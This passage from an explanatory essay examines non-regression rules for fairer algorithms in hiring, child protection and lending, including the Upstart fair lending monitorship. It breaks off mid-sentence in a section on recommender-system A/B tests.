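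On the 20 shared picks the model has a yield of 20%, twice the recruiters' figure, but nobody knows how the model's other 30 picks would have done. If the firm counts them as failures, the model's yield is 4 out of 50, or 8%, and it fails a non-regression rule that it might easily have passed in real use. A developer could most reliably raise that number by making the model agree with the recruiters more often. If the firm leaves the 30 out, it tests the model only on people the recruiters also picked.

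The records contain good evidence that the model would have saved the firm many wasted interviews, since the firm hired only one of the 30 interviewees the model dropped. But no amount of this data can show that the model found good people whom the recruiters had missed. Old records can therefore provide evidence for a model that narrows the recruiters' selection much more easily than for one that widens it.

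Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe two common ways developers get around the missing outcomes. One is to train the model to predict the recruiter's decision, which exists for every applicant. A perfect model of this kind would reproduce the recruiters' decisions. The other is to assume that the firm would not have hired anyone it didn't interview. Both approaches treat the recruiter's decision as a fact about the applicant. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

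### A bonus for unusual applicants

Li and colleagues tested a different approach on data from a Fortune 500 company that was hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs. The data cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of the applicants on the résumé alone. Li and colleagues trained the algorithms on data from the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They then had the algorithms select as many people to interview as the recruiters had, from the 39,947 who applied from 2018 on.

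The published article compares two algorithms, and an earlier working paper, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), includes a third:

- Static supervised learning estimates each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, using the 2016–17 data, and picks the applicants with the highest estimates. It never learns anything new.
- Updating supervised learning works the same way but adds the results of its own picks to its data as it goes along.
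- The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, also updates, but it adds an exploration bonus to each estimate, which is larger for applicants unlike those in the data.

UCB belongs to the same family as the Conservative UCB algorithm for websites, without the floor that protects the baseline. Its score is

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

where B measures how unusual the applicant is. If x is the applicant's list of characteristics, x̄ is the average list, and V is a matrix recording how much the people in the training data varied, then

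B = √( (x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄) )

Suppose the only characteristic considered is whether an applicant has a degree in an unusual subject, and 250 of the 2,500 people the firm has interviewed had one. For a new applicant with that degree, B is 0.06 and the bonus is about 12 percentage points. For an applicant without it, the bonus is about 1 point. If the estimated chances of being hired are 8% for the first applicant and 15% for the second, supervised learning picks the second, but UCB picks the first because adding the bonuses gives scores of about 20 and 16.

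The bonus shrinks as evidence comes in, falling to about 5 points after 750 more interviews with people who have the unusual degree. If their results leave the estimate at 8%, the score is about 13, and UCB goes back to selecting the second applicant, whose score is about 17. So UCB keeps selecting people from a group only if their results are good enough.

UCB was not instructed to increase diversity, though race, ethnicity and gender were among the characteristics it used. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because they differed from most applicants in other ways.

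### What a yield test would let through

The two versions of the study estimate yield by different methods, so the figures are comparable only within a version.

| | Yield, published | Black and Hispanic share of interviews, published | Yield, 2020 | Black and Hispanic share of interviews, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Static supervised learning | – | – | 15% | about 2% |
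| Updating supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% | 30% | about 5% |
| UCB | 27% | 24.3% | 25% | 23% |

Every algorithm beats the recruiters on yield, so a non-regression rule based only on yield would allow all of them. A firm that then chose the algorithm with the highest yield would adopt updating supervised learning. Under that model, Black and Hispanic applicants would get about 96 of 2,275 interviews, compared with about 214 under the recruiters and 553 under UCB. The static model does worst of the three algorithms on both yield and Black and Hispanic representation, and Li and colleagues note that firms commonly train a model once and keep using it.

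Women's share of interviews rose under both published algorithms, from 34% to 41% with supervised learning and to 38% with UCB. A firm that checked its new model only for gender bias would have concluded that the model was fairer than its recruiters.

Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 13% of the applicant pool. If we treat them as one group and everyone else as another, the published shares imply an adverse impact ratio of 0.68 for the recruiters and 0.29 for the updating supervised learning model. A floor at the recruiters' ratio would have ruled out the supervised model. But 0.68 already fails the four-fifths rule of thumb, so that floor would preserve a substantial disparity.

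UCB fails the same rule of thumb in the other direction, selecting everybody else at about 0.48 times the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. It also uses race directly, which is legally risky. Li and colleagues therefore tried a version without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of its selections, close to their share of applicants, and its yield was only modestly lower. However, it selected White applicants at about 0.73 times the rate for Asian applicants, because the algorithm rates Asian applicants as more unusual when it has no data showing that most of the pool is Asian.

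They also tried supervised learning with a quota that required the people selected to match the racial make-up of the applicants. Yield fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters' yield. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so it meant picking about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong the batch was, whereas UCB could pick several in one batch and none in the next.

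### How far to trust the estimates

The study has a selective labels problem of its own, because most of the people the algorithms picked never had an interview. The published yields come from reweighting the applicants who did. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain profile, each interviewed applicant stands in for 20. This works only if the rejected applicants were like the interviewed ones in every relevant trait missing from the data. If recruiters were good at spotting strengths that the data don't record, the algorithms' yields would be too high.

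Li and colleagues could check this because the firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could see hidden quality, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

The random assignment also allows a comparison that does not depend on the reweighting. Some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, the firm hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. Black and Hispanic people made up 9.8% of the high scorers and 6.9% of the low scorers. With supervised learning, the hiring gap was similar (8.5% of high scorers and 5.6% of low scorers), but Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of the high scorers and 13.9% of the low scorers.

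These results also show an improvement in yield, but one far smaller than the headline jump from 10% to 27%. They estimate what the firm would gain by using an algorithm to decide close calls, which is a smaller change than automating the whole screening process. The evidence for some improvement seems solid, but the size of the gain from full replacement is less certain, and nobody has tested these algorithms in live hiring at the firm.

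Another difficulty is that "hired" means that the firm's own interviewers approved of the applicant and the applicant accepted. According to a draft of Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), the hiring team's rubric included cultural fit. Judging recruiters and algorithms by who was hired therefore counts any bias in that judgement as quality. Performance ratings might have been a better measure, but Li and colleagues had usable ratings for only 180 hires. Among these, those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating, while the algorithms' scores had a weak positive relationship with ratings.

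### How good are human recruiters?

The recruiters at this firm were a weak baseline even by the firm's own standard. Among the people they interviewed, those whose résumés recruiters tended to like most were no more likely to be hired than the rest. Haste may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues cite a study of software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

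The best evidence of bias comes from correspondence audits, in which researchers send employers made-up applications that are alike except for a detail such as a name associated with one racial group. The researchers write the applications, so they know the candidates are equally qualified and avoid the problem of selective labels. Li and colleagues summarise a large audit by Kline and co-authors (2022), which found discrimination against Black applicants across a range of firms and industries. Another audit, in Eastern Europe, found that hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. These audits measure who gets a response, though, and an employer can't use them to learn how its own recruiters behave or who would have done the job well.

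Interviewing is a separate human task. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied it with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, reports 67,056 randomised applications, of which 53,660 were in the direct comparison between human and AI interviewers. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before making the hiring decision.

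Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, so if the company had relied on them to judge whether the AI was "no worse", it would have kept the weaker process.

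Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical faults. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

The experiment provides less evidence about fairness. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those with a human. The difference is sizeable, but it reflects applicants' perceptions and doesn't establish that the human interviewers treated men and women differently. People also made all the final decisions, so any bias in how they judged the interviews could have remained when an AI conducted them.

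The AI also changed how recruiters judged applicants. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed than to people they had interviewed themselves, but when deciding on offers, they put less weight on those scores and more on the language test. If a company measures how its recruiters judge applicants before it introduces a tool, that baseline may therefore no longer hold once the tool is in use.

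### Auditing the software and not the recruiters

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check for bias in the automated tools they use to screen candidates. The law does not require an audit when recruiters read all the résumés themselves.

An audit that compares selection rates can detect disparities that a yield test misses. At the Fortune 500 firm, such an audit would have flagged the updating supervised model, whose selection-rate ratio was 0.29, but it would not have required anyone to calculate the recruiters' ratio, which was 0.68.

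Suppose an employer audits a new tool and finds a ratio of 0.75. That is below the four-fifths threshold, so the employer drops the tool and goes back to recruiters whose ratio is 0.68. Black and Hispanic applicants are now worse off, and the employer has no bad audit result to explain. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a disparity becomes a legal and public problem only once it is measured.

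One reason to start with software is that a single tool may screen applicants for hundreds of employers, so one flaw can do far more damage than one biased recruiter. Software is also easier to test, because an auditor can feed it the same résumés with different names and see what changes. Recruiters also vary in how many applicants they pass. At the Fortune 500 firm, a recruiter at the 75th percentile passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th for comparable jobs.

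Ease of testing is less of an advantage with newer systems built on language models. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared two ways of using these models to screen constructed résumés against real job postings. In one, the model judged the résumé in a single call. In the other, an agent acting for the candidate exchanged messages with an agent acting for the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications but not the same ones, and some selections changed when the researchers reran the same procedure. An audit that checked only the overall pass rate would have found the procedures equivalent, even though switching between them would have changed which applicants got interviews. The test involved no real candidates or job outcomes, so it can't show which procedure is fairer or more accurate.

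These are reasons to audit software carefully, but they don't justify leaving recruiters unmeasured. An employer that records applicants' race and sex can calculate its recruiters' selection rates from the same files an auditor would use for the tool. If the audit report showed both ratios, the employer in the example would see that it was about to replace recruiters whose ratio is 0.75 with a tool whose ratio is 0.68.

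A disparate impact claim can challenge a human recruiter's practices as well as hiring software. But somebody has to bring the claim, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how a firm treated everyone else. Federal agencies are also withdrawing from this kind of enforcement. As a result, human screening faces an occasional lawsuit rather than the routine checks that new systems get.

### A trial with outcomes for everyone

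The closest thing to a full test of whether changing a human screening process can reduce disparities comes from child protection. Like recruiters, child protection workers have to decide quickly, on limited information, which cases deserve a closer look. Unlike in hiring, researchers could see what happened to the children whose families the agency did not investigate, because those children still went to hospital if they were hurt. This removes most of the selective labels problem.

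*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports of possible abuse or neglect, and they sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. For a randomly chosen set of households, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score came from an algorithm that used past child welfare records to predict whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The workers could ignore the score. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams' notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

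Children in the households with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The number of investigations did not rise, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. The effect on injuries alone could be chance, but all six components of the index moved in the same direction, which makes the results moderately strong.

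Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had worse results on the index than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how a statistics command handled their variables.

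The clearest change was in which children workers investigated. Among children whose risk score was below the median, workers without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Workers with access investigated the two groups at similar rates, with no detectable increase in harm to the Black children. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the true effect could be much smaller.

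The trial found no sign that the algorithm widened disparities, although it learned from the agency's past foster care placements and critics would reasonably expect its score to pass on any bias in those decisions. One likely reason is that the workers did not simply follow the score. They investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, and their notes suggest that they used the score as a quick summary of a family's history, which left more time to discuss the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together did better on both harm and fairness than the algorithm would have done alone.

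So the trial supports adding an algorithm to a human process, but not replacing the humans. It also shows that a ban can cause harm. Some US states have held off on such tools because of concerns about bias. If the Colorado results are even roughly right, keeping the unaided process would have meant more injured children, and probably more needless investigations of Black families.

### Is beating human recruiters enough?

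Even if all this evidence is right, a biased human process may be too low a bar. At the Fortune 500 firm, a model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 would count as an improvement on the recruiters' 0.68, and the firm could advertise it as fairer than its staff. Yet Li and colleagues' estimates suggest that the firm could have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic applicants while hiring a larger share of the people it interviewed. If the firm has that option, outperforming its recruiters is a poor reason to settle for 0.70.

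The bar also looks lower once many employers use the same software. An applicant whom one recruiter dismisses may do better with the next, because recruiters differ. If ten firms buy one model, the applicant gets the same rejection ten times, even if the model is slightly less biased than the average recruiter. Testing the model against one firm's recruiters would not reveal this. (Wide adoption could also shrink the benefits of exploration, as Li and colleagues point out, because firms would end up competing for the same overlooked candidates.)

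Once software has screened applicants for a few years, the employer no longer has current data on what recruiters would have chosen. The current model then replaces recruiters as the baseline, with whatever disparity it has.

Holding software to a higher standard than recruiters can hurt the applicants the standard is meant to protect. Suppose the city required software to reach a ratio of 0.8 but set no minimum for recruiters, and the best model the firm could find reached 0.75. Of the firm's 2,275 interviews, that model would give about 235 to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the recruiters gave them about 214. If the firm had to reject the model as unfair, those applicants would get around 21 fewer interviews over 16 months than if it had used the model.

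Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the higher standard also applies to the people the software would replace. If it does, the firm has to improve on 0.68 with or without the software, and a demanding standard works as its supporters intend. If it applies only to software, a more demanding standard means the recruiters stay more often. A ratio of 0.8 would mean about 249 interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants. The firm could switch to the 0.75 model now, because it is better than the recruiters, and still have to account for the 14 interviews by which the model falls short of that number.

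## Lending: requiring a fairer model to match the existing model's accuracy

A lender that wants to narrow a racial gap in approvals usually starts with its current model and asks whether a fairer one would predict repayment just as well. Requiring the fairer model to be at least as accurate as the current one is a non-regression rule on accuracy with a margin of zero.

Requiring a fairer model to match the existing model's accuracy favors the existing model. Suppose the lender trained 200 versions of the model, measured their errors on the same test data and kept the version with the lowest error. No other version can then have a lower error on that data, including any with a smaller gap in approval rates between groups. Part of the chosen version's measured advantage is probably luck, because the best of 200 versions is likely to be one that happened to suit that test data. The test also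 leaves out everyone the lender refused, because the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that tests credit models, writes in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) that, in its experience, fairer alternatives often score worse on the lender's chosen metric because the lender optimised the existing model for that metric.

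### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart uses machine learning on its online platform to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. Its model uses credit records and less common data, including where an applicant went to university. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders using such data charged more to people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model and publish the findings. Upstart paid for the work, according to its head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024).

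Upstart's model predicts each applicant's chance of defaulting and of repaying early, which costs the lender interest. A pricing engine turns those predictions into an interest rate. If the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart turns the applicant down.

Consumer lenders outside the mortgage market usually have no record of applicants' race, so Upstart estimated it from surnames and locations. On those estimates, the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants (the exact figure is confidential). Differences in interest rates were too small to trigger further work, and no single variable seemed to be a proxy for race. Relman Colfax set the trigger at 90%, instead of the 80% common in employment, partly because it is easier to adjust a credit model and predict the effect than to redesign a hiring process.

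Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well be true, but Upstart might still have been able to use a fairer model.

The monitor's team searched for a fairer alternative to Upstart's lending model by leaving out different combinations of variables and changing the training settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of the firm's four public reports, lists the conditions an alternative had to meet. The alternative could not perform meaningfully worse than the existing model, and it had to pass ordinary validation checks. It also could not create a significant new disparity for another protected group, significantly worsen an existing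 one, or become much less accurate for one group than for others.

These protections for other groups are looser than a strict floor for each group. In one of Relman Colfax's hypothetical cases, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A strict floor would block this alternative, but the monitor's rules would not, because 0.98 is still well above 0.90.

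Most of the candidates were far too inaccurate or did not reduce the disparity. The team focused on two that did better:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher (figure withheld) | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

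Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, and it thought Model 4 lost too much accuracy. But Upstart had already updated its model by the time the team finished, so Relman Colfax recommended applying the same method to future updates.

Upstart adopted most of the method, including the 0.90 trigger, the search for alternatives and the protections for other groups. It rejected the monitor's test of how accurate an alternative had to be, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on that point.

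Upstart had its own proposals, including adversarial debiasing, a technique in which a second model detects disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Because of the cost, the company planned to use the technique only when a group's ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use an older search method. Hoopes maintained that Upstart's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, in a statement included in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024).

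### Two tests of equal accuracy

Upstart measures accuracy with an error score, where lower is better. To calculate it, the company divides its past loans into equal parts, called folds. It trains the model on all the folds but one and measures the error on the fold it left out. It repeats this for each fold and averages the errors.

Suppose the results for an existing model and a fairer alternative are as follows:

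| Fold | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 473 | 3 |
| 2 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| 5 | 530 | 537 | 7 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The monitor's test starts with the spread in the existing model's errors. From these five folds, the standard error of the average is 10 points, the same figure Relman Colfax calculated for Upstart's real model. On a different set of similar borrowers, the average would have about a 68% chance of falling between 490 and 510, a range Relman Colfax calls the uncertainty interval. The alternative passes because its average of 505 is inside that range. Relman Colfax reasons that Upstart accepted the risk of an error of 505, or even 510, when it chose the existing model, so it would struggle to argue that a model with an expected error of 505 could not meet the same business need.

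Upstart's test uses the differences in the last column. A fold that is hard to predict for one model is usually hard for the other, so subtracting one model's error from the other's removes most of the shared variation. The average difference is 5 points, with a 95% range of about 3 to 7. Since that range excludes zero, the alternative is less accurate and fails the test.

Upstart has the better method for deciding whether the alternative is less accurate. An unusually difficult group of borrowers might raise both models' errors, to 520 and 525, but the alternative's error would still be 5 points higher. Upstart argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would make its models less accurate.

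The uncertainty interval is also an odd measure of how much accuracy a lender can give up, because its width depends on how much testing the lender does. Relman Colfax calculated an interval of about 10 points on either side with 5 folds and about 5 points with 15, though it considered the second figure too narrow. Model 2 passes either way, but a model that was 7 points worse would pass with 5 folds and fail with 15, even if the lender's business hadn't changed.

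But the monitor had a good objection to Upstart's test too. With enough data, a paired comparison can detect a difference too small to matter in practice. Upstart seems to recognise this when it updates its own models, because it typically wants an improvement of at least 1 point to justify the cost of the change. Yet a fairer model that was reliably half a point worse would still fail its test for alternatives.

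The lender could combine the two approaches by measuring the difference in accuracy directly and comparing it with a limit agreed in advance. The alternative in the table probably loses no more than 7 points of accuracy, so it would pass if the limit were 10 points but fail if it were 5. The disagreement was therefore largely about how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller disparity, which neither statistical test determines.

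### How much a few points matter

Relman Colfax also tested whether such a difference would affect the business. It trained two simpler models, one with a smaller disparity for Black borrowers, on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the other. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it beat the other model on two of five subsets.

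This suggests that much of an existing model's lead can disappear when conditions change. But this was a single test on one quarter's loans, and it did not use Upstart's full model. The team had also used later loans, including some from the test period, to decide which variables to remove.

The fairer models look worse on estimated profit, where a fall of 3.6% is not trivial, but the estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct. If Model 2 approves someone whom the existing model classifies as a bad risk, the calculation includes the loss that the existing model predicts, even if that person would have repaid. Any disagreement between the two models therefore counts as a mistake by Model 2. The assumption is doubtful, because all three models predicted too many defaults in a test on past borrowers, and Model 4 did so the least.

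Upstart would have earned more in fees under either alternative, because more applicants would have accepted loans. The banks and investors would have borne the direct losses and might have taken their money elsewhere.

The team also checked whether the fairer models would lend to more people who could not repay. Model 2 identified defaulters essentially as well as the existing model, so its higher error may have come mostly from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters but was also less likely to label a good borrower a probable defaulter.

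### What other lenders accept

Most lenders settle these questions in private. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American financial institutions test their models. The regulated institutions all had fair lending teams and procedures, but no common standard for how much accuracy a fairer model could lose.

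Some firms trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one within 1–2% of the best performance. Others accepted no loss in performance, and a former regulator described several companies as "0 change". One interviewee recalled modellers who started with a score of 0.50 on KS, a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from people who repay, and would reject alternatives that scored 0.49 or 0.48. Another had worked with modellers who would treat a change of 0.000001 in a similar measure as meaningful.

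The same firms might tolerate larger drops in performance for other reasons. A model's performance tends to drift as borrowers and the economy change, and one interviewee described letting it fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining. This person asked why a drop that was harmless in that case was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity.

The comparison is imperfect because lenders tolerate drift to avoid the cost of retraining, and a fairer model that starts out less accurate will drift too. Still, a lender that routinely operates with a 5% loss of accuracy can hardly claim that a 1% loss would threaten its business. Relman Colfax reports that some institutions already apply the same limit to drift and to fairer models.

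One firm compared a model's predictions for each racial group with that group's historical default rate, and considered the model low-risk if it did not make the disparity between groups worse. Under this non-regression rule, a gap as large as the historical one is acceptable, even if part of that gap existed because earlier lenders had charged one group higher interest, which made its loans harder to repay.

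The way firms look for alternatives also favours the existing model. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one variable at a time and retrains. Several said this no longer works for complex models, which can often recover the same information from other variables. Many firms also keep racial data away from the people who build the models, for fear of breaking the law against using race in decisions. An engineer described modellers who were told only that they had to change a model and never saw the results they needed to work out how.

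Even when the fair lending team finds a good alternative, executives can reject it and accept the legal risk. Black and colleagues caution that their sample is not representative and includes nobody from smaller institutions. The interviews therefore show that practices differ widely but can't be used to estimate how common each one is.

### The case for strict parity

Upstart argued that it differed from a traditional bank because it depends on outside investors who are very sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions. Hoopes told American Banker that prudential regulators, who oversee the financial health of banks, had given no sign that they would accept less accurate predictions of default. He also recalled the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders pursued volume without caring whether borrowers could repay.

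Stephen Hayes, who led Relman Colfax's team, replied that a model's accuracy always changes once it is in use. He thought a lender was probably fooling itself if it expected half a percentage point on a development metric to decide whether it made a profit.

The subprime comparison is weak for Model 2, which identified defaulters about as well as the existing model. The argument about investors is stronger, because they may move their money if one company accepts a small loss of accuracy and its competitors do not. But this supports applying the same margin to every lender, not setting the margin at zero.

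Accuracy can also matter to the people fair lending law protects. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) simulated a lender that gains access to new data especially informative about a minority group.

| | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 49.4% | 43.3% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 50.5% | 12.7% | 43.8% | 41.1% |

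The new model widens the approval gap, lowering the adverse impact ratio from 0.89 to 0.81, yet it refuses far fewer creditworthy people from the minority group. Under a rule based only on approval rates, this would be a step backwards. Caro and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the conflict, so it does not show how common the conflict is in real lending.

Under the usual reading of the law, a lender can justify any disparity with even a slight gain in accuracy if no fairer model achieves the same gain. Caro and colleagues find this troubling. They would weigh the size of the gain against the size of the disparity, and would also count differences in accuracy between groups as a disparity.

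### "Equally effective" and its rivals

The law does not clearly require either strict parity or a margin. The phrase "equally effective" comes from *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision that interpreted an employment discrimination statute Congress has since amended. Some courts still use the phrase in other areas of law, and one federal court took it to mean comparable, not identical.

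Relman Colfax lists several looser phrases that federal agencies have used. The test in the official commentary on the credit rules was whether a fairer practice could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well". Examiners' procedures referred to an "approximately equally effective" alternative, and 1997 guidance to national banks to a "comparably predictive" variable.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development's 2013 rule required only that another practice "could" serve the lender's interests. In 2020 the department adopted the "equally effective" standard and added that the alternative must not impose materially greater costs, but a court blocked those changes before they took effect. The department restored the older approach in 2023 and explained that an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more.

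These differences could decide a case about Model 2. The model fails if "equally effective" means no measurable loss, but probably passes if it need only be able to serve the lender's interests. Under "reasonably be achieved as well", the result depends on whether a court prefers the monitor's test or Upstart's. Relman Colfax thought a court would likely accept its approach, but conceded that one might not and knew of no decision on a comparable case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its credit rules, a change that the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) is challenging in court.

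### Do equally accurate, fairer models exist?

Requiring equal accuracy does less to protect the existing disparity if many models are equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes among the same 1,000 applicants. The first refuses 60 creditworthy people from a disadvantaged group. The second refuses only 30 and makes more of its mistakes elsewhere, so it approves 30 more creditworthy people from that group with the same overall accuracy. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they search for it.

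Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when a lender could remove a disparity completely without losing anything. They define the lender's utility as

U = share of good borrowers approved − λ × share of bad borrowers approved

where λ is the weight the lender gives to approving bad borrowers. If group 1 has the higher rate of repayment, a rule with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

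U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers overall, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each group who would repay.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 800 in group 1 and 600 in group 2 would repay, and λ is 1. A perfect model would approve exactly those people. The way to equalise approval rates that loses the least utility would be to refuse 200 good borrowers from group 1. The bank would then approve 1,200 of the 1,400 good borrowers, for a utility of about 0.86. A more realistic model might approve 80% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones, for a utility of 0.5. Because this is far below 0.86, a rule with equal approval rates could match the realistic model's utility.

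This rules out the argument that different repayment rates make a disparity mathematically unavoidable, except when a model is already extremely accurate. It does not give the bank a usable model, because the fairer rule may depend on information about who will repay that no real model has.

Lenders might also object that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fairer rule with at least the same utility exists is NP-complete, so the search can be very slow in the worst case. But they also show that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule almost as fair as the best one. The worst-case difficulty is therefore a weak objection if the law requires only a meaningful improvement. However, a real lender has only a sample of past applicants, so the proof does not guarantee that it will find such an improvement.

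Past data alone also can't establish whether an alternative is better. Imagine a rule that approves only the people in the old records who repaid, and everyone in a newer set of applications. It has perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for new applicants. Somebody who has seen the data can almost always construct a rule that looks better than the lender's model. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a court could reasonably expect it to perform in future. They still require its expected accuracy to be at least as high as the existing model's. The same caution should apply to the existing model, because its advantage over the alternatives also comes from past data.

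The experiments used very simple searches. The researchers retrained models with different random seeds or random samples of the training data, picked the one with the smallest disparity out of up to 100, and tested it on held-out data. In the Adult dataset, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap in selection rates fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point and utility rose slightly. With single decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 points without a statistically clear loss of utility. With logistic regression, it fell by 1.7 points, but utility also fell. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the initial gap was tiny, the search produced no reliable improvement.

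So by training more models, a lender can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. But these figures compare the chosen model with the average of the candidates, and a lender normally uses the candidate with the best score, which is harder to match.

More deliberate methods may do better. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, mention earlier work on mortgage models that reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy. Several of them work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns for searches for less discriminatory models. Relman Colfax, however, commonly finds at least some loss of accuracy.

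Searching also creates a record that a plaintiff could use against the lender. In the Adult experiments, the model that looked fairest during the search was the fairest on new data only 30% to 73% of the time, and on the German records less than 2% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against penalising firms for this, because a firm that never searched would have no rejected models for a plaintiff to find.

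## Recommender systems: changes that may not reduce engagement

An online platform can compare a new model with its current one more easily than a bank or an employer can, because it can run both at once. A recommender system, or ranker, decides which posts, songs or videos each user sees and in what order. In an A/B test, engineers give a new ranker to a random sample of users and compare them with a second sample who still use the current ranker, which serves as the baseline. A change that reduces harm can still fail the test if people spend slightly less time on the platform.

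### The test a change has to pass

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses A/B tests to decide whether to release a change. Each test has success metrics, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which it must not lower by more than a set margin. In one example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music, and the guardrail is podcast minutes, in case listeners switch from podcasts to music. To pass, a change needs a clear gain on at least one success metric and an acceptable result on every guardrail.

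Guardrails use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the change does too much damage until the data show otherwise. If δ is the true effect on the metric and m is the margin, the team starts from

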